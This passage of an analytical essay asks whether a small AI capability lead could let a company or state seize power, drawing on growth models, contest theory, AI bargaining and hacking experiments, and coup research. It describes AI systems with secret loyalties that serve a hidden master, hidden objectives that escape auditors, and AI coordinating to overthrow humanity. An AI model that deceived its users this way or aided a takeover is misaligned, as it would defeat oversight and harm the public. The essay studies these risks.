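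Davidson's published work on the initial speed-up gives lower figures. In a 2025 model by Daniel Eth and Davidson, automation makes software progress three to six times as fast, which would fit one to two years' worth into four months. In November 2026 Davidson wrote that even without further acceleration, automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, or 8 to 12 months' worth in four months. Three years' worth therefore requires the loop to keep accelerating after automation, so a 40% chance fits his view that this could go either way. At two to three times the normal pace, the same rival would be only six to nine months' worth of progress behind when it reached the point where automation began. Measured by time horizons, that is still a large gap, but it is far short of the 30 years of industrial-era progress that Kokotajlo thought would be enough.

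### What helps rivals catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's search for good ideas. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a graph of how performance rose as the model did more computation on each answer. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that even this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A company that keeps its methods secret still reveals that its results are possible, so its competitors know which research directions to pursue.

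Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's outputs, not published research. The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with China has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

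The disagreement matters for how long rough parity can last. If distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, American companies could widen the gap by detecting it and cutting off the accounts that do it. If Chinese labs depend mostly on their own research and on published ideas, blocking distillation would make less difference. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so it cannot close the part of the gap that comes from unreleased systems.

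Theft can close part of a lead. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are kept in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If a rival six months behind stole the leader's newest weights, it would immediately close a 3.2-fold gap in time horizon. The stolen model could then help with the rival's own research, so the rival would gain more from a single theft as AI becomes more useful for AI research.

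Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A government that is a year behind can therefore run systems as capable as last year's best on a far larger scale than the leader could afford then. This helps with defence, where a system often only has to be good enough to find a particular flaw or spot a particular kind of fraud. It helps less with overtaking the leader, because the leader's costs fall too.

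### What keeps a lead open

Chip controls aim to slow the follower's training and limit how many copies it can run. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before then, Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. If so, its newest model would be about six months old on average instead of three. That alone would add three months to its average lag, which equals the entire gap that Raschka measured.

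The controls also give China a reason to make do with its own chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that one of its models already served substantial live traffic on Huawei's chips. But running a model is less demanding than training a leading one, and China still has far less computing power overall.

A leading company can slow its rivals by keeping its ideas secret. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the November assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions also keep courts, legislators and competitors from knowing how large the lead is. A usurper would want both effects. But secrets get harder to keep as more people need to know them, and an AI company needs many researchers as long as AI cannot replace them.

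Delaying a release has a less obvious effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three delays:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

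Delaying the training and use of new models should shrink Anthropic's lead, if only slightly. The pause on releases could widen it, because Anthropic can keep using a model that its customers cannot, and competitors have no new outputs to distil. A pause meant to prevent misuse by outsiders would then bring the company closer to the exclusive access that someone inside it would need to seize power.

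None of these delays is long. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated in December that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small partly because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the law applied to every American lab, the gaps between them would stay roughly the same, but Chinese labs could use the time to catch up unless China adopted the same rule. At the current doubling time, 60 to 90 days of progress amounts to a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. A lag of three months could almost disappear if American progress stopped completely during the wait, but it would not, because people and older models would continue the research.

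OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Rivals could catch up while the leader waited at a limit, so labs would tend towards rough parity as long as they all respected the limits, including in unreleased models.

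### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Even if rivals have equally good AI, the leader might use its head start to become much richer than them. Davidson examines this possibility in the Forethought essay, which he calls speculative and tentative. A country that came to produce nearly everything could dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, this cannot happen, because their relative sizes stay the same, as Buterin noted about AI. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output, which pays for still more. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson models this with the equation

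*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. With *k* = 0.001, a country that starts at 25 grows at 2.5% a year to begin with, and one that starts at 20 grows at 2%.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
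| 10 | 33 | 25 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 38 | 500 | 83 | 6 |

The follower is always ten years behind. Its output reaches 25 in year 10, 50 in year 30 and 100 in year 40. But as growth speeds up, a ten-year lead produces a larger gap in output. The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 40, so it must fail before then, when the country runs into physical limits. The leader becomes 99 times as rich as the follower only about five weeks before that date, when its economy would be doubling in under three weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology. If the limits are stricter, growth will slow while the follower is still a serious competitor.

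Davidson also argues that countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow the other 75% if they worked together. To outgrow the rest, a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would be about 73%.

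No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Cutting off trade would therefore be expensive at first. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

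He finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy inventions that the leader worked hard to make, and they can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn the most from work abroad, such as advising German workers on building robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots and could tax whatever they produced.

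Stopping this would take a large government effort and make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that the United States would make that effort as it is now governed. He thinks a small group that had seized power might, because it would care more about dominance than prosperity, and because obedient AI could run the government and much of the economy for it. This economic route from control of one country to control of the world starts only after a successful coup, so it is not evidence that a small lead would make the coup succeed.

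A single company would find it harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, whose total Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. In his example, a company buys $1 trillion worth and has nine months before competitors catch up. If its machines could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. He expected a doubling time of about a year once AI could do all human work, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because AI might have improved so much by the time it could do all human work.

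Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Davidson was too cautious. He argued that if progress were as fast as in AI 2027, a country much smaller than the United States could use a six-month lead to outgrow the rest of the world, as long as there was no war or trade embargo. His example was Israel with 5% of the world's computing power. He noticed that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up too soon, so he assumed that it needed six more months. By then, he thought, Israel would be mass-producing advanced robots and weapons while the United States was still converting its first factories.

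Davidson answered that the software explosion might slow down years before the industrial one. Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's and have time to build. Companies such as ASML could also refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could steal ASML's data, hire its staff or buy from its suppliers. Davidson thought that the most valuable knowledge was on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads, and that starting again with the suppliers would take months.

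Their disagreement is largely about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Davidson accepts that a leader could win if it owned more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the software explosion, but he doubts that machines would double in under three months that soon. Nobody has evidence from comparable conditions. A leader whose AI stays near human level would not be in those conditions, so Davidson's original doubts about diffusion carry more weight in that case.

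### RAND's model of economic dominance

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a leading bloc and a following one to examine when an early lead reinforces itself. The leader has a decisive economic advantage, in this sense, when the gap keeps widening faster than the follower can respond. This does not imply that the leader can win a war.

The model tracks three gaps: in the quality of AI (*x*), in how widely each economy uses it (*z*), and in hardware. It measures them in logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, and while there is enough hardware, the first two change as follows:

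*dx*/*dt* = *λₓx* + *βz*

*dz*/*dt* = *ρx* + *λ*_z*z*

The two *λ* terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A term is negative if copying closes the gap and positive if the gap feeds its own growth. The term *β* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and *ρ* measures how much better AI increases its use. If both *λ* terms are negative, the gaps still widen when *βρ* is larger than *λₓλ*_z. In one of Sytsma's examples, both *λ* terms are −0.2 and both *β* and *ρ* are 0.9. If the two gaps start equal, each grows at a rate of 0.7 times its size per year, so it doubles about every year even though copying is fairly fast.

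A bloc cannot use more AI than its chips and power stations allow, so hardware limits slow a leader down at first. But a richer bloc can build more data centres, learn more from using them, and become richer still. These limits can then protect the leader from its competitor.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. Between 20% and 24% of the runs in each group converged. In 39% to 62%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

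With fast investment, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start. The share of runs that converged hardly changed. So in this model a short lead can become overwhelming, and whether it does depends much more on the feedback than on the length of the head start.

However, the headline percentages are weak evidence of how likely this is in reality. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *λₓ*, meaning that better AI directly widened the leader's advantage in AI. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs, or 2,500, had a positive value. About 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the range had been mostly negative, dominance would have been rare.

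The upper end of that range also depends on a guess about how much rivals would copy. Sytsma took Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automation would speed up software progress and assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed as a lasting advantage after rivals copied its advances. People who expect rivals to keep up would dispute that number. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries, and assumes that AI can replace any worker and reliably does what its owners want.

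In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median run with self-reinforcing AI took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap, and the fastest took about three. Without self-reinforcing AI, the median was about 14.5 years. At the median pace, other countries would have about a decade or more to see the lead growing.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response, slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI but in only 12% with it. Weaker action taken earlier often worked better than strong action taken late. A follower would therefore have to act while the gap still looked modest, and secrecy about what the leader's best systems can do would make that harder.

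## How an edge in capability turns into a chance of winning

A leader whose AI is 10% better than a rival's might win almost every conflict with that rival or barely more than half of them, depending largely on how much luck affects the result. A sprinter who runs 10% faster than everyone else wins every race, but a poker player who is 10% better than the others still often loses.

Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two such formulas, which he thought could apply to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits alike. In the ratio form, a side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *b* with probability

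*p* = *a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*).

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest. If *m* is close to zero, the result is almost a coin toss, and if it is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins. With a 10% edge (*a* = 1.1, *b* = 1), the stronger side wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5 and 87% if *m* is 20.

Nobody has measured *m* for a struggle between rivals with AI, and its value would depend on how strength is measured. If strength grows only with the square root of a test score, a contest with an *m* of 20 behaves, in terms of the score, as if *m* were 10, and a 10% higher score wins 72% of the time. Nobody has shown that METR's time horizons measure strength either. If they did, the 3.2-fold advantage that a six-month lead currently gives would win 76% of the time even at *m* = 1.

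AI is also only part of each side's strength, along with soldiers, money and legal authority. If AI made up a fifth of that strength, a 10% edge in AI would be a 2% edge overall, and even at *m* = 20 the leader's chance of winning would drop from 87% to 60%. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University reaches a similar view in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), using examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. He expects AI to provide only a few decisive advantages because of bottlenecks outside AI and opponents' countermeasures. The leader's superiority may also be too small and brief to be decisive. He also thinks that even a decisive advantage in one activity doesn't bring victory without a plan for using it.

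Hirshleifer's second formula depends on the difference between the two sides:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*b* − *a*))),

where *k* does the job of *m*. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. In the difference form it keeps some chance. Hirshleifer expected this form to fit conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges, information is imperfect, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Most power struggles are closer to that than to a battle on an open field.

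If everyone's AI improves at the same rate, a side with a 10% edge keeps the same chance of winning in the ratio form, but its chance rises in the difference form. With *k* at 0.04, the difference form gives the leader a 60% chance when the strengths are 110 and 100, and a 69% chance when both double to 220 and 200.

A side's strength also depends on how much effort it commits. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, which uses the difference form, the two sides fight equally well, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort, the other commits none, and the first has a 93% chance of winning. A usurper may care about winning far more than any single official cares about stopping it, and that could matter more than a 10% edge in AI.

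### Several opponents

A usurper usually has to beat more than one opponent. If there are four and the contests are independent, an 87% chance against each gives a 57% chance of beating them all (0.87⁴). At *m* = 5, the chance of beating all four is 14%. The table compares this case with two others for a leader of strength 1.1 and four opponents of strength 1.

| *m* | One opponent | Four in turn, independently | Four in turn, adding each loser's strength | Four acting together |
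|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 8% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 62% | 14% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 87% | 57% | 87% | Almost zero |

One victory can make the next much easier. For example, a company that takes over a competitor gains its chips and staff. If the winner gains the loser's full strength, it enters the second contest at 2.1 against 1. When decisiveness is high, the first contest then almost entirely determines the overall outcome, so the opponents' best chance is to stop the leader at the start.

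If the four act together, the leader faces a combined strength of 4. High decisiveness, which makes a small edge most valuable against divided opponents, now makes that edge nearly worthless because the leader is the weaker side. Real coalitions are weaker than this sum suggests, since members quarrel and leave the fighting to each other. Some may also join the leader, as the local allies of Cortés did. Whether they unite also depends on whom they expect to win, and such expectations are central to how coups succeed.

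The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If the leader's plan relies on one software flaw that all four opponents share, the leader will probably beat all of them or none, so its chance of complete success is closer to 87% than to 57%.

### Numbers against quality

A side with worse fighters can make up for it by having more of them. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many more in 1916. Suppose two forces of *A* and *B* units shoot at each other, and each unit of the first destroys enemies at a rate *α* and each unit of the second at a rate *β*. Their losses are

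*dA*/*dt* = −*βB* and *dB*/*dt* = −*αA*.

It follows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if *αA*² is larger than *βB*² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Number is squared because each extra unit both adds fire and gives the enemy another target. A 1.5-fold edge in quality therefore has the same effect as having about 22% more units, since the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22.

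As Hirshleifer points out, the stronger force always wins in Lanchester's equations, which makes them the limit of the ratio form as *m* goes to infinity. The square law applies only if every unit can attack any enemy unit. If units fight one against one, strength is quality times number, and a side needs 50% more units to cancel a 1.5-fold edge in quality.

A recent simulation gives some evidence that, when AI models do the fighting, a side's chance of success can rise more than in proportion to its numbers. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) had four AI-directed defenders guard an area against AI-directed intruders for 40 simulated seconds. At least one intruder got through in 35 of 450 runs (8%) when there were two intruders, and in 196 of 450 (44%) when there were four. If each intruder had kept the same independent chance of getting through,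 doubling their number would have raised the rate to only about 15%. A likely reason for the larger increase is that the extra intruders forced the defenders to spread out.

The same simulation shows that extra defenders can add little if they duplicate each other's work. In runs where no defender sent false reports, intruders got through 29% of the time when each defender chose its own task and 15% of the time when an automatic auction settled conflicts between defenders, with the same model in both cases. On a perfect network, two or more of the uncoordinated defenders were doing the same job in 68% of checks, and the auction cut this to zero. Likewise, an actor with a thousand copies of a model gains little from them if they all work on the same thing.

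### Computing capacity as a number of copies

An actor with more chips can run more copies of its model, and the gaps can be very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives about 1,112,000 for SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. Huawei's site has about 7% as much computing power but draws 18% as much electricity, because Huawei's chips provide less computing power per watt.

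If both sites ran the same model equally efficiently, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for each one at Horinger. How far the extra copies could make up for lower quality depends on how much each additional copy adds.

| Strength grows with | Units needed to cancel a 1.5-fold edge in quality | Edge in quality that 14 times as many units would cancel |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the number | 1.2 times as many | About 190-fold |
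| The number | 1.5 times as many | 14-fold |
| The square root of the number | 2.25 times as many | 3.7-fold |

Lanchester's square law is the least plausible of these for AI, because his reason for squaring the number mostly disappears when copies of a model are writing software or planning a campaign rather than shooting at each other. Searching for software flaws is closer to the second row, because copies can divide up the files. The third row probably overstates the advantage of having more copies when they share blind spots and keep having the same ideas.

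Comparing two sites also exaggerates the gap between most rivals. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use Colossus 2, so none of them can fill it with its own copies. Segal reported a ratio of about five to one between the American and Chinese totals for 2025. American companies also differ widely from one another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025, although the two companies' best public models are close in ability. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so even a short delay in building can leave a company far behind.

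Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) makes the best-known argument that human-level AI could win by numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. On these assumptions, the chips used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and could find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them.

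These numbers are not yet achievable. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, enough to run 22 million copies if each needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed and no chip is ever idle. That is about a fourteenth of his number, though a single site would reach it in a little over two years if the record keeps doubling every seven months. His figure for the computation each copy needs was also a tenth of the central estimate in the report he used, and at that estimate Colossus 2 could run only about 2 million copies.

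More importantly, the humans in Karnofsky's scenario have no AI on their side. AI systems work together to overthrow humanity, and he supposed that even the systems people turned to for help might join the attack. He thinks that the objection that a balance of power would stop any one actor is reasonable against many AI horror stories, but that it doesn't help when the AI systems coordinate against everyone. A human usurper with a small lead faces rivals who also have millions of AI copies, so the usurper's chances depend on their share of the total. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced systems. A government with a model nearly as good as the usurper's could therefore run more copies than the usurper by taking over chips that now do other work.

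### When unequal AI systems bargain

Bargaining experiments show how much an edge in capability helps when AI negotiates for both sides. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets.

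To measure how much money a weaker model loses, they took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 deals that every pairing completed. R1 got 6% off the retail price when buying from itself and 11–17% off when buying from three weaker models. As sellers, the weaker models received 9.5% less money than R1 on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, received 14% less. As buyers, they paid only 1–2% more than R1. GPT-3.5 is roughly two years older than R1, so even a lead far longer than today's changed prices by at most about a seventh.

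Weaker models also made worse mistakes. A small Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for R1. The results may understate how much an edge matters when one side can force the other to accept its terms, as in a coup against a government, because a seller in this experiment can refuse a bad offer and lose only the sale.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the test with real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude models trade for them without human intervention. In two of the four parallel markets, participants had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or roughly 13% of the average price of about $20.

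The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with Opus rated theirs, and of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. This casts doubt on the idea that rivals will hold a leader in check, because they can only resist an advantage they are aware of. But the participants were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and people watch someone they suspect of trying to seize power much more closely than they watch the price of a small purchase.

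In other tests, results were mixed on how consistently more capable models bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that model capability determined how much value agents created in supply-chain bargaining and how reliably they avoided contracts that left them worse off. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger Gemini models did better, but found no such pattern across all the models it tested. Buyers facing a monopoly did worse whichever model they used. A strong bargaining position can evidently protect a side whatever model it uses, and courts and governments start with one when they deal with a company.

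### Attackers against defenders

Hacking contests are closer to real conflict. In attack-and-defence capture the flag, each team tries to steal hidden pieces of text, called flags, from the other's computers while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 such contests in which both teams used Claude Sonnet 4. Most ended in ties, as one would expect of equals. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that ties were also the most common result when a model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, even though these models were unequal. But many ties may mean only that neither side achieved much, since the matches lasted just 20 minutes and models succeeded at only 20–40% of such challenges.

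Contest success functions normally assume that one side wins. But a tie between a usurper and the existing government leaves the government in place, so frequent ties favour the government even if a usurper with the lead in AI wins most of the contests that don't end in a tie.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated company networks, and either another copy of Opus or a much smaller model, alias2-mini, defended them. When alias2-mini was the attacker on a set of test networks, it captured none of 164 flags, while Opus captured 67. But as a defender on two of these networks, it did almost exactly as well as Opus. On the larger of the two, the attacker took 20 of 30 flags when there was no defender and none when either model defended every machine.

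The defenders had large advantages, including administrator access and knowledge of the network that the attacker had to discover for itself. On the larger network, they won by blocking nearly all connections. This made the servers unreachable, which no bank or hospital could allow for long. Defence looked stronger than attack in the earlier contests between equal models too, but this changed when defenders also had to keep services available and stop the attack completely.

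Two more realistic networks gave defenders 30 minutes to prepare. In the first, a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none when either model defended, though the smaller model, alias2-mini, benefited from protections already in place. In the second, a company network that required more judgement, Opus reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it did not change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one at routine defence and be useless against the same attacker on another network. Each combination had few runs, so the percentages are rough, and how attack and defence change as models improve is a separate question.

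In the drone simulation by Ullah and colleagues, the defenders rather than the intruders got the stronger model. All intruders used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. When the models could freely set their own team's priorities, four intruders got through in 23 of 30 runs against defenders using the same cheap model, but in only 7 against defenders using GPT-6.1 Sol. Defenders using the cheap model also limited breaches to 7 of 30 runs when it could choose only among options the researchers had written in advance. This suggests that good rules can make up for a weaker model on a familiar task.

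A simple trick then removed most of the stronger model's advantage. Ullah and colleagues showed the defenders pictures of the intruders disguised as birds. Over five runs with 20 intruders in all, two teams using GPT-6.1 Sol destroyed 20 and 14 without the disguise, but only 4 and 2 with it. A one-sentence warning raised both teams to 14. The game was two-dimensional and paused while the models thought, so it is weak evidence about real drones. It does show that *m* need not be fixed for a given contest. The value of an edge can fall to almost nothing when the opponent finds a weakness, then recover once the leader learns of it.

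### Persuasion and model size

A usurper who avoids violence needs to persuade voters, officials or soldiers, and larger models are only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared their final views with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

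In one study, ten times as much training computation made a model 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. On this trend, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest in the study would gain only about 3.2 points. The later stages of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The version from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, which probably used about 12 times as much computation, moved them by 9.1.

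A follower can catch up in persuasion without catching up in general ability. When Hackenburg and colleagues added a system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

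An extra point or two could still decide a close election if the leader reached most voters and its opponents did not. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. But the participants were paid to take part, and nobody argued the other side. In a real campaign, rivals could use their own models to answer false claims. A usurper would also have to persuade officers and judges to break the law, which is much harder than changing a survey answer.

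## Courts, legislatures and soldiers as opponents

A usurper who cannot persuade officers and officials to break the law might replace them with AI systems that will. This complicates the claim that people with equally powerful AI would keep each other in check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made that claim in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups when discussing the danger that a few people might have abilities nobody else had. They also described two dangers that can arise even when everyone's AI is equally good.

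### Loyalty and access

AI systems have singular loyalty if they openly obey one leader rather than the law. Davidson gave an example in Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. During a crisis with China, the United States rushes AI into its armed forces, and the president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough supporters to win the argument. The president can then ignore courts and legislators, because nobody who commands any force will stop the president. This plan doesn't require advice from a brilliant AI, because it is obvious.

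If one group controlled the AI that did the work of soldiers and officials, opponents with equally good AI could not easily undo that control. They could not install their own software on the army's machines, and an AI that advises a judge or a senator has no legal authority to give orders. The danger depends on whether AI can do this work at all, and it does not require one group to have better AI than its rivals.

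A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually serves someone else. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies best placed to arrange this. A chief executive could have the company's internal AI build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations, including models used by the government or the army. A capability gap helps to hide the loyalty, because auditors with weaker AI may miss what a stronger system has concealed, but auditors also need access. In an experiment that Forethought cites, teams that could inspect a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor whose AI was as good as the company's might therefore still fail if the company withheld its records.

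Davidson thinks a company would find this plan risky. Someone might discover the loyalty years later with a new test, provided a copy of the model survived. The company would also have to transfer the loyalty to the AI systems that control an army's equipment, and there might be hundreds of different specialised ones.

Exclusive access means having AI that rivals lack, but Davidson doubts that this would be enough by itself to seize power. He thinks it would most obviously be used to get advice on making the government's or the army's AI loyal. Seizing power without loyal systems would probably take AI that could design powerful new weapons and build them in secret, which is far beyond what a lead of a few months would provide near human level.

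| Risk factor | What the usurper has | Does it need a capability gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI in the government or army that openly obeys one leader | No, but the AI must be able to do the work of officials or soldiers |
| Secret loyalty | AI that pretends to serve an institution | Not strictly, but a gap makes it much harder to detect |
| Exclusive access | AI that opponents cannot use | Yes |

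Secret loyalty can also give a usurper a hidden advantage over opponents who use the same model and so appear equally equipped. The model could do its best work for the usurper and give everyone else poor work or misleading advice.

How much a lead matters therefore depends on who holds it. A head of state may not need one, because he or she already has the authority to decide whom the state's AI obeys. The head of a company lacks that authority and would need a lead large enough to make up for it.

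### Why a minority of soldiers can win

A usurper does not need most of the army. According to Forethought, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such cases by describing a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to make the same choice as the others. His theory draws on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. It is hard to tell who is winning during a coup, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of choosing the wrong side.

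Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts Singh's theory of coups with two older ones. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The other treats it as an election among officers, who support the side they agree with. Singh rejects the first because soldiers from the same country rarely want to fight each other to the death. He rejects the second because most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

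A simple calculation shows why beliefs can matter so little. Suppose an officer prefers the government, and that supporting it is worth *g* to them. Ending up on the losing side, whichever it is, costs them *c*. If they think the coup will succeed with probability *p*, supporting the government is worth *g* − *pc* and supporting the coup is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. They will therefore join the coup if

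*p* > ½ + *g*/(2*c*).

If avoiding the losing side matters ten times as much to the officer as staying loyal, the officer changes sides once the coup seems more than 55% likely to succeed. If both matter equally, the officer never changes sides.

A coup can succeed simply because people expect it to, since everyone is guessing what everyone else will do. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. Some call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, partly because their claims to have the army's support are easier to believe. The head of an AI company would have no military rank, so soldiers would have little reason to expect their colleagues to obey.

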